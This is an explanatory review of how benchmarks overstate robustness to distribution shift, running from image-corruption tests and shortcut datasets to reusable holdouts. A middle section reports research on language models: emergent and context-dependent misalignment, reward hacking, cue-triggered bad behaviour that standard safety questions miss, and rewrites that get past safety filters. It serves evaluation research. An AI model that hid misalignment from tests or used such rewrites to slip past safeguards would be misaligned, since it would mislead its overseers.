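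Mintun and colleagues turned this resemblance into a number. They pass a set of images through a trained network before and after a transform *t*, and average the change in f̂, the activations of the network's last hidden layer:

f(t) = average over images x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

Transforms that alter images in similar ways have similar values of f, even if their code has nothing in common. The *minimal sample distance* (MSD) between an augmentation scheme p_a and a corruption p_c is then

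d_MSD(p_a, p_c) = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

Here A is a finite sample of transforms from the scheme (100,000 in the main experiments), and E[f(c)] is the average over examples of the corruption. MSD is small if at least one sampled augmentation is close to the typical corruption.

A more obvious measure, the distance between the two averages ‖E[f(a)] − E[f(c)]‖, predicts error poorly because a network needs only occasional examples of a corruption to learn to handle it. Suppose f were a single number, 0 for impulse noise (stray bright or dark pixels) and 10 for motion blur, and a scheme used noise 5 per cent of the time and blur otherwise. The scheme's average would be 9.5 away from noise, but its nearest sample would be at distance 0. When Mintun and colleagues trained on real mixtures of the two, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noise was almost zero,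 even though the distance between averages grew steadily as that share fell. Moving a few per cent of the coins in CoinRun had a similar effect.

To test MSD more widely, they trained a model with each of the 512 subsets of nine basic transforms. The rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6 on 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise. It was weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. Published augmentation methods mostly followed the same trend, so a developer can exclude all the test corruptions by name and still train on transforms that closely resemble them.

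### Ten dissimilar corruptions

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike any in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns. Corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C might also be harder, so they considered only sets of ten on which a baseline model's average error was within 1 per cent of its error on ImageNet-C. They sampled 100,000 such sets, measured each one's distance from ImageNet-C, and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance. They chose this procedure before seeing how the augmentation methods performed, so they could not pick corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

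The resulting benchmark is called ImageNet-C-bar. The table gives error rates in per cent, and the last two columns give each method's lead over the baseline in percentage points.

| Method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Lead on ImageNet-C | Lead on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
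| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, loses most of its lead over the baseline when tested on the new corruptions instead of ImageNet-C. Its error rises from 49.3 to 56.6 per cent, while the baseline's stays near 58. The error of AutoAugment, which combines transforms that an automated search found helpful on clean images, rises by only 0.7 points. Patch Gaussian therefore goes from beating AutoAugment by 5.7 points to trailing it by 0.9.

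Five models that rely mainly on changes such as a different architecture or more training data, rather than on augmentation, did not get consistently worse. Their errors changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points. The baseline was also stable, so the new corruptions are probably not just harder.

The baseline also lets us separate two parts of the gap between the known shift and other shifts. Its change of −0.4 points estimates the difference in difficulty, and the remaining 7.7 points of Patch Gaussian's change estimate overfitting to the known shift. The 7.7 points are probably more than the gap to an average corruption, because Mintun and colleagues deliberately looked for distant corruptions. A random draw from all plausible corruptions would include some that resemble noise.

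Every method still beats the baseline, and AugMix and DeepAugment keep more than half of their leads, so some of the progress on ImageNet-C was real. But the averages depend heavily on individual corruptions. Two of the ten are a type of noise and a checkerboard of blanked-out squares. Without them, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3 per cent and Patch Gaussian's 57.2, against 57.4 for the baseline.

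Stylized-ImageNet repaints training images in the style of artworks. The repainted images look like none of the corruptions, but the method's error still rises by 3.4 points on the new set, so resemblance doesn't explain every loss. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the method mostly helps with corruptions of fine detail, which are rarer in the new set.

### The corruptions as a very small dataset

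Mintun and colleagues draw an analogy with ordinary machine learning. The augmentations act as a training set and the corruptions as a test set, and the task is to learn to ignore image damage in general. Both sets are tiny, since several augmentation schemes use around ten basic transforms and ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions. A method tuned and tested on those 15 corruptions is like a classifier tuned and tested on the same 15 images, which few people would trust.

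Mintun and colleagues mainly recommend splitting the corruptions themselves into training, validation and test sets, and making the validation and test corruptions dissimilar. ImageNet-C includes extra corruptions for validation, but in their view these are too similar to the test corruptions.

Even 15 overstates the number of independent tests. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure how far two corruptions test the same thing. They define a model's robustness R to a corruption as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. They then train three copies of a model: m1 with corruption c1 as an augmentation, m2 with c2, and a standard model with neither. The *overlapping score* is

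O(c1, c2) = max{ 0, ½ × [ (R(m1, c2) − R(std, c2)) / (R(m2, c2) − R(std, c2)) + (R(m2, c1) − R(std, c1)) / (R(m1, c1) − R(std, c1)) ] }

where R(m1, c2) is the robustness of m1 to c2, and so on. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested corruption itself. If training on blur raised robustness to blur from 0.5 to 0.9, and training on noise raised it to 0.7, the first fraction would be 0.2/0.4, or one half. Identical corruptions score 1, and corruptions that give each other no benefit score 0.

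ImageNet-C's three noises overlap strongly with one another, and corruptions that damage texture overlap in general. The average score therefore rewards robustness to texture damage several times over. ANT, which trains on noise designed to fool the model, improved on a standard model by 21 points on the three noises, four blurs and pixelation, but by only 5 on the other seven corruptions. (These points are on a scale that divides a model's error by that of an older network, AlexNet.)

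Laugros and colleagues also looked for corruptions that ImageNet-C doesn't cover. They found two that don't overlap with any of its 15 corruptions: *border*, which paints over the edges of a picture, and *obstruction*, which covers a square part of it. Three of four methods with good ImageNet-C scores did worse than the standard model on both. DeepAugment had an error score of 60 on border images, against 53 for the standard model.

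The checkerboard corruption in ImageNet-C-bar also covers parts of the image, and it gave similar results. DeepAugment, ANT and Stylized-ImageNet did worse than the baseline on the checkerboard and on the other two occlusions, border and obstruction. AugMix beat the baseline on the checkerboard and border and matched it on obstruction. DeepAugment's 6.7-point lead on ImageNet-C-bar is an average over ten corruptions, which hides its weakness on occlusions.

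Laugros and colleagues propose adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it does not overlap with any already included. Checking for overlap requires training a separate model for each corruption, but computing the scores for all of ImageNet-C took only two weeks on a single graphics processor.

### Suppressing one proxy and exposing another

A method built for one shift can make a model perform worse under another when a dataset contains several proxies, which vision researchers call *shortcuts*. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, in which a model has to tell city cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95 per cent of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both match in 90.25 per cent of images, exactly one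 in 9.5 per cent, and neither in 0.25 per cent.

The table shows how far accuracy falls from its level under training conditions when one or both proxies are misleading. SUBG discards training images until all the groups it has labels for are the same size.

| Method | Accuracy, training conditions | Fall: background misleads | Fall: object misleads | Fall: both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
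| SUBG, background labels | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| SUBG, both labels | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When SUBG has labels only for the object, it removes the accuracy drop from misleading objects but makes the drop from misleading backgrounds nearly four times as large. The three other label-based methods that Li and colleagues tried also widened the gap for whichever proxy, object or background, had no labels. On a benchmark that varied only the objects, SUBG would have looked almost completely successful. When SUBG has both sets of labels, the gaps nearly close, but accuracy under training conditions falls to 71.1 per cent, probably because so few images remain.

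Methods that guess the labels had the same problem. JTT trains a first model, then reweights the examples that model got wrong. When the first model trained for one pass through the data, JTT reduced the background gap to 8.1 points, but the object gap grew to 13.3. With two passes, the background gap was 23.3 points and the object gap was 5.3. Standard training picks up the background first and the object later, so the length of the first model's training determines which proxy JTT corrects.

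Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each type of image alteration and combines the layers at test time. It avoids the trade-off, but a developer has to know the number and kinds of proxies.

They also found an accidental proxy in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a standard model's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. Training against reliance on texture increased the watermark's bias towards the answer "carton" from 30 to 36 points on one measure. UrbanCars is the stronger evidence, because the carton class has only 50 test images and the six-point increase amounts to three pictures.

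*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a theory of the effect using a simplified linear model, in which the intended feature and each proxy have a weight. A proxy adds its weight when it points to the right answer and subtracts it when it misleads, and the model is correct if the total is positive. With invented weights of 2 for the car, 4 for the background and 3 for the object, a car with a misleading object and a normal background gets 2 + 4 − 3 = 3, so the model is right. Training that removes reliance on the background leaves 2 − 3 = −1, so the model is now wrong. Its weight on the object hasn't changed, but the background no longer compensates for it.

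The worst case improves in the same example, from 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst combination of proxies never falls as training covers more proxies, although accuracy on particular combinations can. The SUBG results fit this pattern, because the drop in accuracy when both proxies mislead shrank even as one of the single-proxy gaps grew. Worst-group accuracy alone would therefore not show the damage to particular combinations, and testing one proxy at a time could fail to show the improvement in the worst case.

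Experiments with neural networks mostly agree with the theory. Alavi added watermarks to pictures of land and water birds, so that both the watermark and the background were proxies. Training on images with varied backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent but lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5. A harsher test added eight artificial proxies to pictures of cats and dogs and covered four of them in training. Accuracy on images where only the other four were misleading fell by 42.4 points on average, and none of the 15 combinations improved. Training thoroughly on the published proxies of a known-shift benchmark could likewise make models worse on unpublished ones.

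### Comparisons of many methods

In other experiments, gains do carry over, including to naturally occurring shifts. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested methods on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, a method introduced in the same paper, reduced the error from 63.9 to 53.2 per cent. They also found that performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blur tracks performance on naturally blurry photographs. But every method's error rate roughly doubled on French shopfronts when the training pictures came from North America, and no augmentation helped much.

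Mintun and colleagues' explanation fits these results well. Renditions and blur change texture and fine detail, as the augmentations do, but French shopfronts differ in architecture. If the explanation is right, a gain on an artificial shift should carry over to a real one to the extent that the two change images in similar ways.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) provide the broadest evidence of progress from that period in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They compared 19 methods on six datasets, training more than 85,000 models. They tested three types of shift: an irrelevant attribute correlates with the label in training but not in the test, some values of an attribute are rare in training, or some values are missing from training. Unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, they found clear improvements over plain training, but most of the gains came from augmentation and from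 pretraining on ImageNet. Specialized domain-generalization algorithms gave limited benefit, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also found.

No method was best in every case. Augmentations learned by a generative network worked best when an attribute was spuriously correlated with the label, and pretraining worked best when some attribute values were rare. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but harmful on images of cells. On a dataset of simple coloured shapes, every method handled new shapes perfectly when the task was to name the colour, but not new colours when the task was to name the shape. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from a dataset alone which method will work best.

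Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found the same inconsistency among spurious correlation benchmarks, where the best methods on one do poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem, but this works only for problems that practitioners already know about.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, which compared plain training with eight specialized methods for models that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks across 95 combinations of training and test conditions in action recognition, motor fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis, and selected models without using the test domains. The method MBCD did best at recognizing kitchen activities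 from video and sound, with 64.87 per cent against 59.78 for plain training. On motor faults it came last, with 69.14 per cent against 69.90 for plain training. Blurring the test videos in another dataset moved one method from second place to seventh.

Dong and colleagues describe the improvements over plain training as marginal, but their figures are somewhat more encouraging. When models trained on several domains, three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had higher average accuracy than plain training on every dataset and combination of inputs, by 0.4 to 8.3 points. Still, on a dataset of actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, the best specialized method using video and sound reached 70.95 per cent, far below the 92.81 per cent reached by a model trained on the test domain.

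General-purpose models trained on web data show an even sharper contrast between shifts. The largest version of CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, scored 91.08 per cent on the same human, animal and cartoon actions without training on the dataset. On kitchen activities it scored 32.95 per cent, far below plain training. Dong and colleagues attribute the higher score to web data that already cover such changes of visual style.

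Training on web data can make a model familiar with a known shift even if no developer intended it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images with ImageNet-C's kinds of damage in LAION, a public collection of web images used for training. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, so they designed six new, more artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The new distortions separated 58 models much more clearly, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers. The claim that these distortions were unfamiliar rests partly on their difficulty, which is weaker evidence than the matched difficulty of ImageNet-C-bar. The team also compared image features and found that LAION's were closer to those of ImageNet-C than to those of the new distortions. For models trained on web data, a high ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect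 exposure to blur and noise during training.

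## Language models that pass the standard safety questions and fail altered ones

Tests of language models come closer to measuring goals than tests of image classifiers do, because a model's answers can show a willingness to deceive or harm people. These tests have known shifts too. Much of the evidence concerns *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset.)

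Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer requests for Python code with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also found a feature inside GPT-4o that represents a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Narrow training may therefore teach the model a character as well as a habit, which would explain why the bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects.

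Researchers commonly test for emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, including "How do I make a quick buck?" and a question about what the model would ask for if it had one wish. They typically sample 100 answers to each question and have another language model judge how many are misaligned. Both the questions and the shift from coding to conversation are public, and eight questions are a small sample of possible conversations.

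### Matched standard and altered prompts

Developers commonly use three mitigations. They can mix benign examples into the bad data, fine-tune on benign examples afterwards, or use *inoculation prompting*, the technique from the restaurant-review example, in which they ask for the bad behaviour during training but not when the model is in use. All three looked successful in earlier work. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, as measured on 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues.

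Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these mitigations remove the misalignment or confine it to certain contexts. They use the term *conditional misalignment* for misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the bad training data. To detect it, they compared answers to the standard questions with answers to altered versions containing such cues.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Adding "in the maritime industry" to a question about how to make a quick buck raised the rate from zero to 4.3 per cent. A general truthfulness test also missed the problem, since the fine-tuned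 model scored no worse than the original.

The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it in various proportions with ordinary helpful conversations. In the altered condition, they asked the same eight questions but added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for these mixes and two other treatments described below.

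| Training | Model | Standard questions | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
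| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

In Betley and colleagues' work, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions about 20 per cent of the time. When a tenth of the training data was benign, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent. A developer who used only the standard questions could not tell a model trained on 20 per cent insecure code from one trained on 90 per cent. The coding prompt drew no misaligned answers from GPT-4o before fine-tuning, so the prompt alone doesn't cause the misalignment.

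Under the coding prompt, the average rate over the eight questions rose with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some questions, including the one about a wish, sometimes fell as that share increased. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models at the shares where the rate fell and ruled out chance variation.

Training on benign examples after the insecure code reduced misalignment much more than mixing the two did. After 10,000 benign examples, the coding prompt still drew misaligned answers about ten times as often as the standard questions did, but the rate was only 0.41 per cent, or roughly ten of the 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three trained models). Some misalignment survived, but the term "hidden misalignment" makes the problem sound bigger than it was.

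Mixing also had benefits. Coding cues raised the misalignment of Betley and colleagues' original model from 20 to 65 per cent, compared with 25.0 per cent for the 90 per cent mix. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may not have used identical cues. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that the mitigations often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and reduce it on altered ones, and that they may be worth using if developers know their limits.

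Dubiński and colleagues knew what the bad data looked like and wrote the altered prompts to resemble it. The prompts are therefore not a random sample of shifts, and 25.0 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Someone who didn't know the data would have trouble guessing the cue, but this cue at least would turn up often, because people ask models for output in code formats every day.

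### Inoculation prompting

Two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the technique in October 2025. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. When tested without this prompt, models trained this way gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the unmodified data. They propose that the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, so the model can fit the data with less change to its general behaviour. Instructions unrelated to the behaviour did not work, which supports this explanation.

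Tan and colleagues also reported that some system prompts about writing code could still trigger the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts that don't mention code can trigger it too. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested it with harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Several of these instructions led the inoculated models to give misaligned answers at substantial rates, but did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on versions trained on secure code. The highest rate across all the prompts they tried was 31 per cent.

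A related approach is to have the user in the training data give a legitimate reason for the bad behaviour. In a dataset by Betley and colleagues, users request insecure code for teaching, and models trained on it had seemed fine. When Dubiński and colleagues put the eight questions inside a similar message about preparing class materials, 7.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, but only 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's were.

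Results also vary with the wording of the inoculation prompt. One dataset teaches a model to answer as Hitler would when the question contains a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of responses to prompts with that formatting. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them then gave that name in at most 1 per cent of responses. But repeating the inoculation prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent, and many answers also adopted the persona when the prompt said *never* to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under instructions very close to the original wording.

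These experiments trained models on fixed examples that usually came from another model. Companies also use reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this with *on-policy* data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the training answers came from another model and the inoculation prompt was repeated at test time, 21.6 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to the eight questions were misaligned. When the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, the rate was 11.6 per cent, and similar or opposite instructions produced no misaligned answers. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

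Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the repeated prompt was 18.4 per cent after training on answers that another model wrote without reasoning. It was 3.1 per cent when the data included that model's reasoning, possibly because the reasoning explains why a wrong answer is appropriate. Training on the same data with the reasoning removed gave 6.3 per cent, so these explanations can account for only part of the improvement.

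O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to separate training from use more cleanly. They invented a word with no prior associations and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in the context the word names. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the word in the system prompt, and tested it without the word. Its rate of risky advice was 21 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompt but not trained on the documents. Its average misalignment on six broader tests, including the eight questions, was 17 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other model.

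The method was no better overall than ordinary inoculation prompting, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. Prompts similar in meaning to the training prompts also raised misalignment, even without the invented word. The sentences around a new word in the training prompt can act as cues even when the word itself starts with no associations.

### Safe in conversation, misaligned in agentic tasks

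MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic case in 2025. They studied models that had learned *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and had become more broadly misaligned. They then used human feedback to safety-train the models on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. As Dubiński and colleagues describe the results, misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests but persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions on a user's behalf. On some of these tests, up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this *context-dependent misalignment*.

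This finding is less open to the objection that researchers searched for a cue to make the model fail. Agentic work is a common use of language models, and a developer could include it in a test without knowing about the bad data. These models would have passed a chat benchmark of any size.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, and reported that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this better result, including that the training was on-policy, that the model reasoned in writing, and that reward hacking is less closely associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona is. These explanations are untested because they did not run experiments with reinforcement learning.

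### Leaving out a whole dataset

Some developers screen a model's inputs with a separate classifier that flags malicious prompts, which makes it easier to measure what a narrow test misses. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. He trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it processed each prompt, and scored them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts randomly into five parts, then trains on four and tests on the fifth. *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing tests on each dataset in turn after training on the others, as DomainBed does with domains.

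Fomin reports AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The classifier therefore ranks 4 pairs in 1,000 wrongly when its training data includes prompts from the same source, and 88 when it does not. The gap in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models.

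One likely reason is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognizing a prompt's source often reveals the right label. A classifier trained to identify the source did so correctly 96.6 per cent of the time. But the gap also appeared on datasets with both kinds of prompt. Removing 14 features that seemed to track the source barely changed the result, and Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and training the classifier to ignore the source, did not close the gap either.

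The average is also a poor guide to any particular new source. In the Llama experiments, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower on a left-out dataset than on test prompts from a dataset seen in training. A classifier built on Llama caught 98.9 per cent of one collection of attacks on AI agents, while one built on a small Qwen model caught none. As Fomin notes, the method can still understate the loss in practice if prompts in different datasets were collected in the same way, and it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

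Completely new prompts can produce a much bigger drop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one screening model classified 91.0 per cent of public benchmark prompts correctly, but only 33.8 per cent of 145 new ones. The new prompts were less explicitly harmful, and so probably harder to classify. Without a comparison matched for difficulty, like the one behind ImageNet-C-bar, we can't tell how much of the 57-point drop comes from overfitting.

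### Rewriting requests without changing their meaning

Rewriting a request without changing its meaning tests whether a model's safe behaviour depends on the meaning or the wording. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) compared how much such rewriting reduces safety and usefulness. They used artificial written forms outside normal language, and first taught the models to work with them through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt.

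Rewriting the questions raised the rate of harmful answers from 13.3 to 74.3 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, from 2.3 to 43.0 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0 to 12 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. It also made GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash more likely to agree with a user's wrong opinion and to choose stereotyped answers. GPT-4.1 mini remained useful on rewritten questions. Its score fell from 62.7 to 53.0 per cent on a test of general knowledge, but rose slightly on science questions and from 83.0 to 88.0 per cent on mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash's usefulness fell by at most 7.3 points.

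Some of the data used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini contained harmful material in the new form, so the fine-tuning results need careful interpretation. Li, Sovrano and colleagues left such material out in a separate test with Llama3-8B, and the model still gave harmful answers far more often to rewritten requests (40.3 per cent) than to the originals (1.7 per cent). The gap can therefore arise without harmful training examples, although they make it worse.

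Few people write in artificial forms like these, so the rates do not predict how models respond when users merely phrase things differently. *Intent Laundering* (2026) tests something closer to that case. It reports that same-intent rewrites in ordinary language raised the share of unsafe answers from 3.86 to 87.54 per cent on one public safety dataset and from 10.55 to 79.10 per cent on another, averaged over ten models.

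### Selection or narrow training

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, but the gaps in this section could also arise without recognition. Researchers may try many mitigations and keep the ones that help models pass the known questions, which is overfitting to the shift. Or the training may change behaviour only in the contexts it covers, an effect it would have even if nobody involved had seen the test.

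The gap may arise because methods are selected for doing well on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both judged their mitigations with questions from Betley and colleagues' work, so these methods became popular partly because they do well on those questions. But Dubiński and colleagues used the same training settings for every mix of insecure and benign data, and the gap appeared without any search for a mix that passed. Fomin used mostly standard settings for his classifiers, and when he chose which part of a language model to read, he chose by accuracy on the left-out datasets, which should have narrowed the gap. Narrow training therefore seems sufficient to produce such gaps, although selection may widen them.

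Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, show that narrow training can easily look like a successful mitigation. In their experiments with insecure code, training a model under one neutral system prompt and testing it under another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment. Training with one irrelevant prompt also reduced it. When they replaced a fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings, the benefit of inoculation disappeared in this setting. They conclude that part of the measured benefit comes from changing the prompt between training and testing, but that inoculation also has a real effect when it works properly. They could not determine how large each part is, and they trained only one model per condition.

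None of these studies directly tested the effect of selecting mitigations by their scores on the standard questions. To do so, researchers could take a large pool of mitigations, pick one group for its high scores on those questions and another at random, and test both on altered prompts. If the first group had a wider gap between standard and altered prompts, the difference between the two groups' gaps would measure the effect of selection.

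The answer would affect what benchmark designers should do, because keeping the kind of shift secret can prevent selection but doesn't broaden narrow training. A secret test that covers the right contexts can expose the failures narrow training causes, but developers would still have to train their models on a wider range of situations to fix them.

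## Reusable holdouts: what they guarantee and why the guarantee stops at one shift

Test items are the easiest part of a benchmark to keep secret, but every score the maintainers release reveals a little about them, so a secret test set becomes less reliable with use. A *reusable holdout* limits what each answer reveals, which keeps the test set valid over many queries. It is mathematically proven to protect against overfitting to the sample, but the terms of the proof also show why it doesn't protect against overfitting to the shift.

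### How scores leak a secret test set

Ordinary margins of error assume that an analyst chose the question before seeing the data. *Adaptive data analysis* studies what happens when each question depends on the answers to earlier questions about the same data. A leaderboard is a typical case, because developers use each score to decide what to submit next. After a few rounds, their models are no longer independent of the test items, even though no developer has seen those items.

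*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates the leak with an attack that involves no learning from the data. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses at n secret binary labels, keeps the lists that got at least half the labels right, and submits their majority vote. The kept lists are slightly better than chance by luck, and voting adds up these small advantages. The final list beats 50 per cent by an amount of order √(k/n). For 4,000 labels and 1,000 random lists, the roughly calculated score is about 61 per cent.

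Blum and Hardt ran the attack under scoring rules like those of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final list got a strongly inflated public score but did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Ordinary developers don't submit random guesses, and reusing a holdout has usually done them far less harm.

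One safe alternative is to use new test items for every question, but the number of items then grows in proportion to the number of questions, k. Adding random noise to the answers requires fewer items. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) reports that efficient algorithms can do this with about √k items, and under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can use fewer. For 10,000 questions, that means a factor of around 100 instead of 10,000. Reusable holdouts reduce the number of items further by answering fewer questions in full.

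### Thresholdout line by line

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) introduced the Thresholdout algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The developer can use the training set in any way. The maintainers keep a holdout of n items, which the developer can access only through the algorithm.

A query is a function φ that gives each item a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a model classifies the item correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let E_t[φ] be the average of φ on the training set, E_h[φ] its average on the holdout, and P[φ] its average over the distribution from which the holdout came. P[φ] is the true score, which nobody can observe directly.

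The maintainers choose a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes small values the most likely. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw noise γ with scale 2σ, and set the working threshold to T + γ.
2. When a query arrives, check the budget. If B is below 1, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise, draw new noise η with scale 4σ, and check whether |E_h[φ] − E_t[φ]| is greater than T + γ + η.
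4. If it isn't, return the training score E_t[φ] and leave the budget alone.
5. If it is, return E_h[φ] + ξ, where ξ is noise with scale σ. Reduce B by 1 and draw a new γ.

Suppose T is 0.04 and a model scores 0.91 on the training set. If it scores 0.90 on the holdout, the answer will almost certainly be 0.91, and the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 0.80 on the holdout, the answer will be something like 0.803, and the budget falls by one.

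The threshold hides the small fluctuations that the random-guess attack exploits. The noise in the comparison makes it hard to find the exact holdout score by submitting many slightly different queries, and the noise in the answer obscures how much any single item contributed. The budget limits how many informative answers the developer can get.

### The theorem and why privacy implies it

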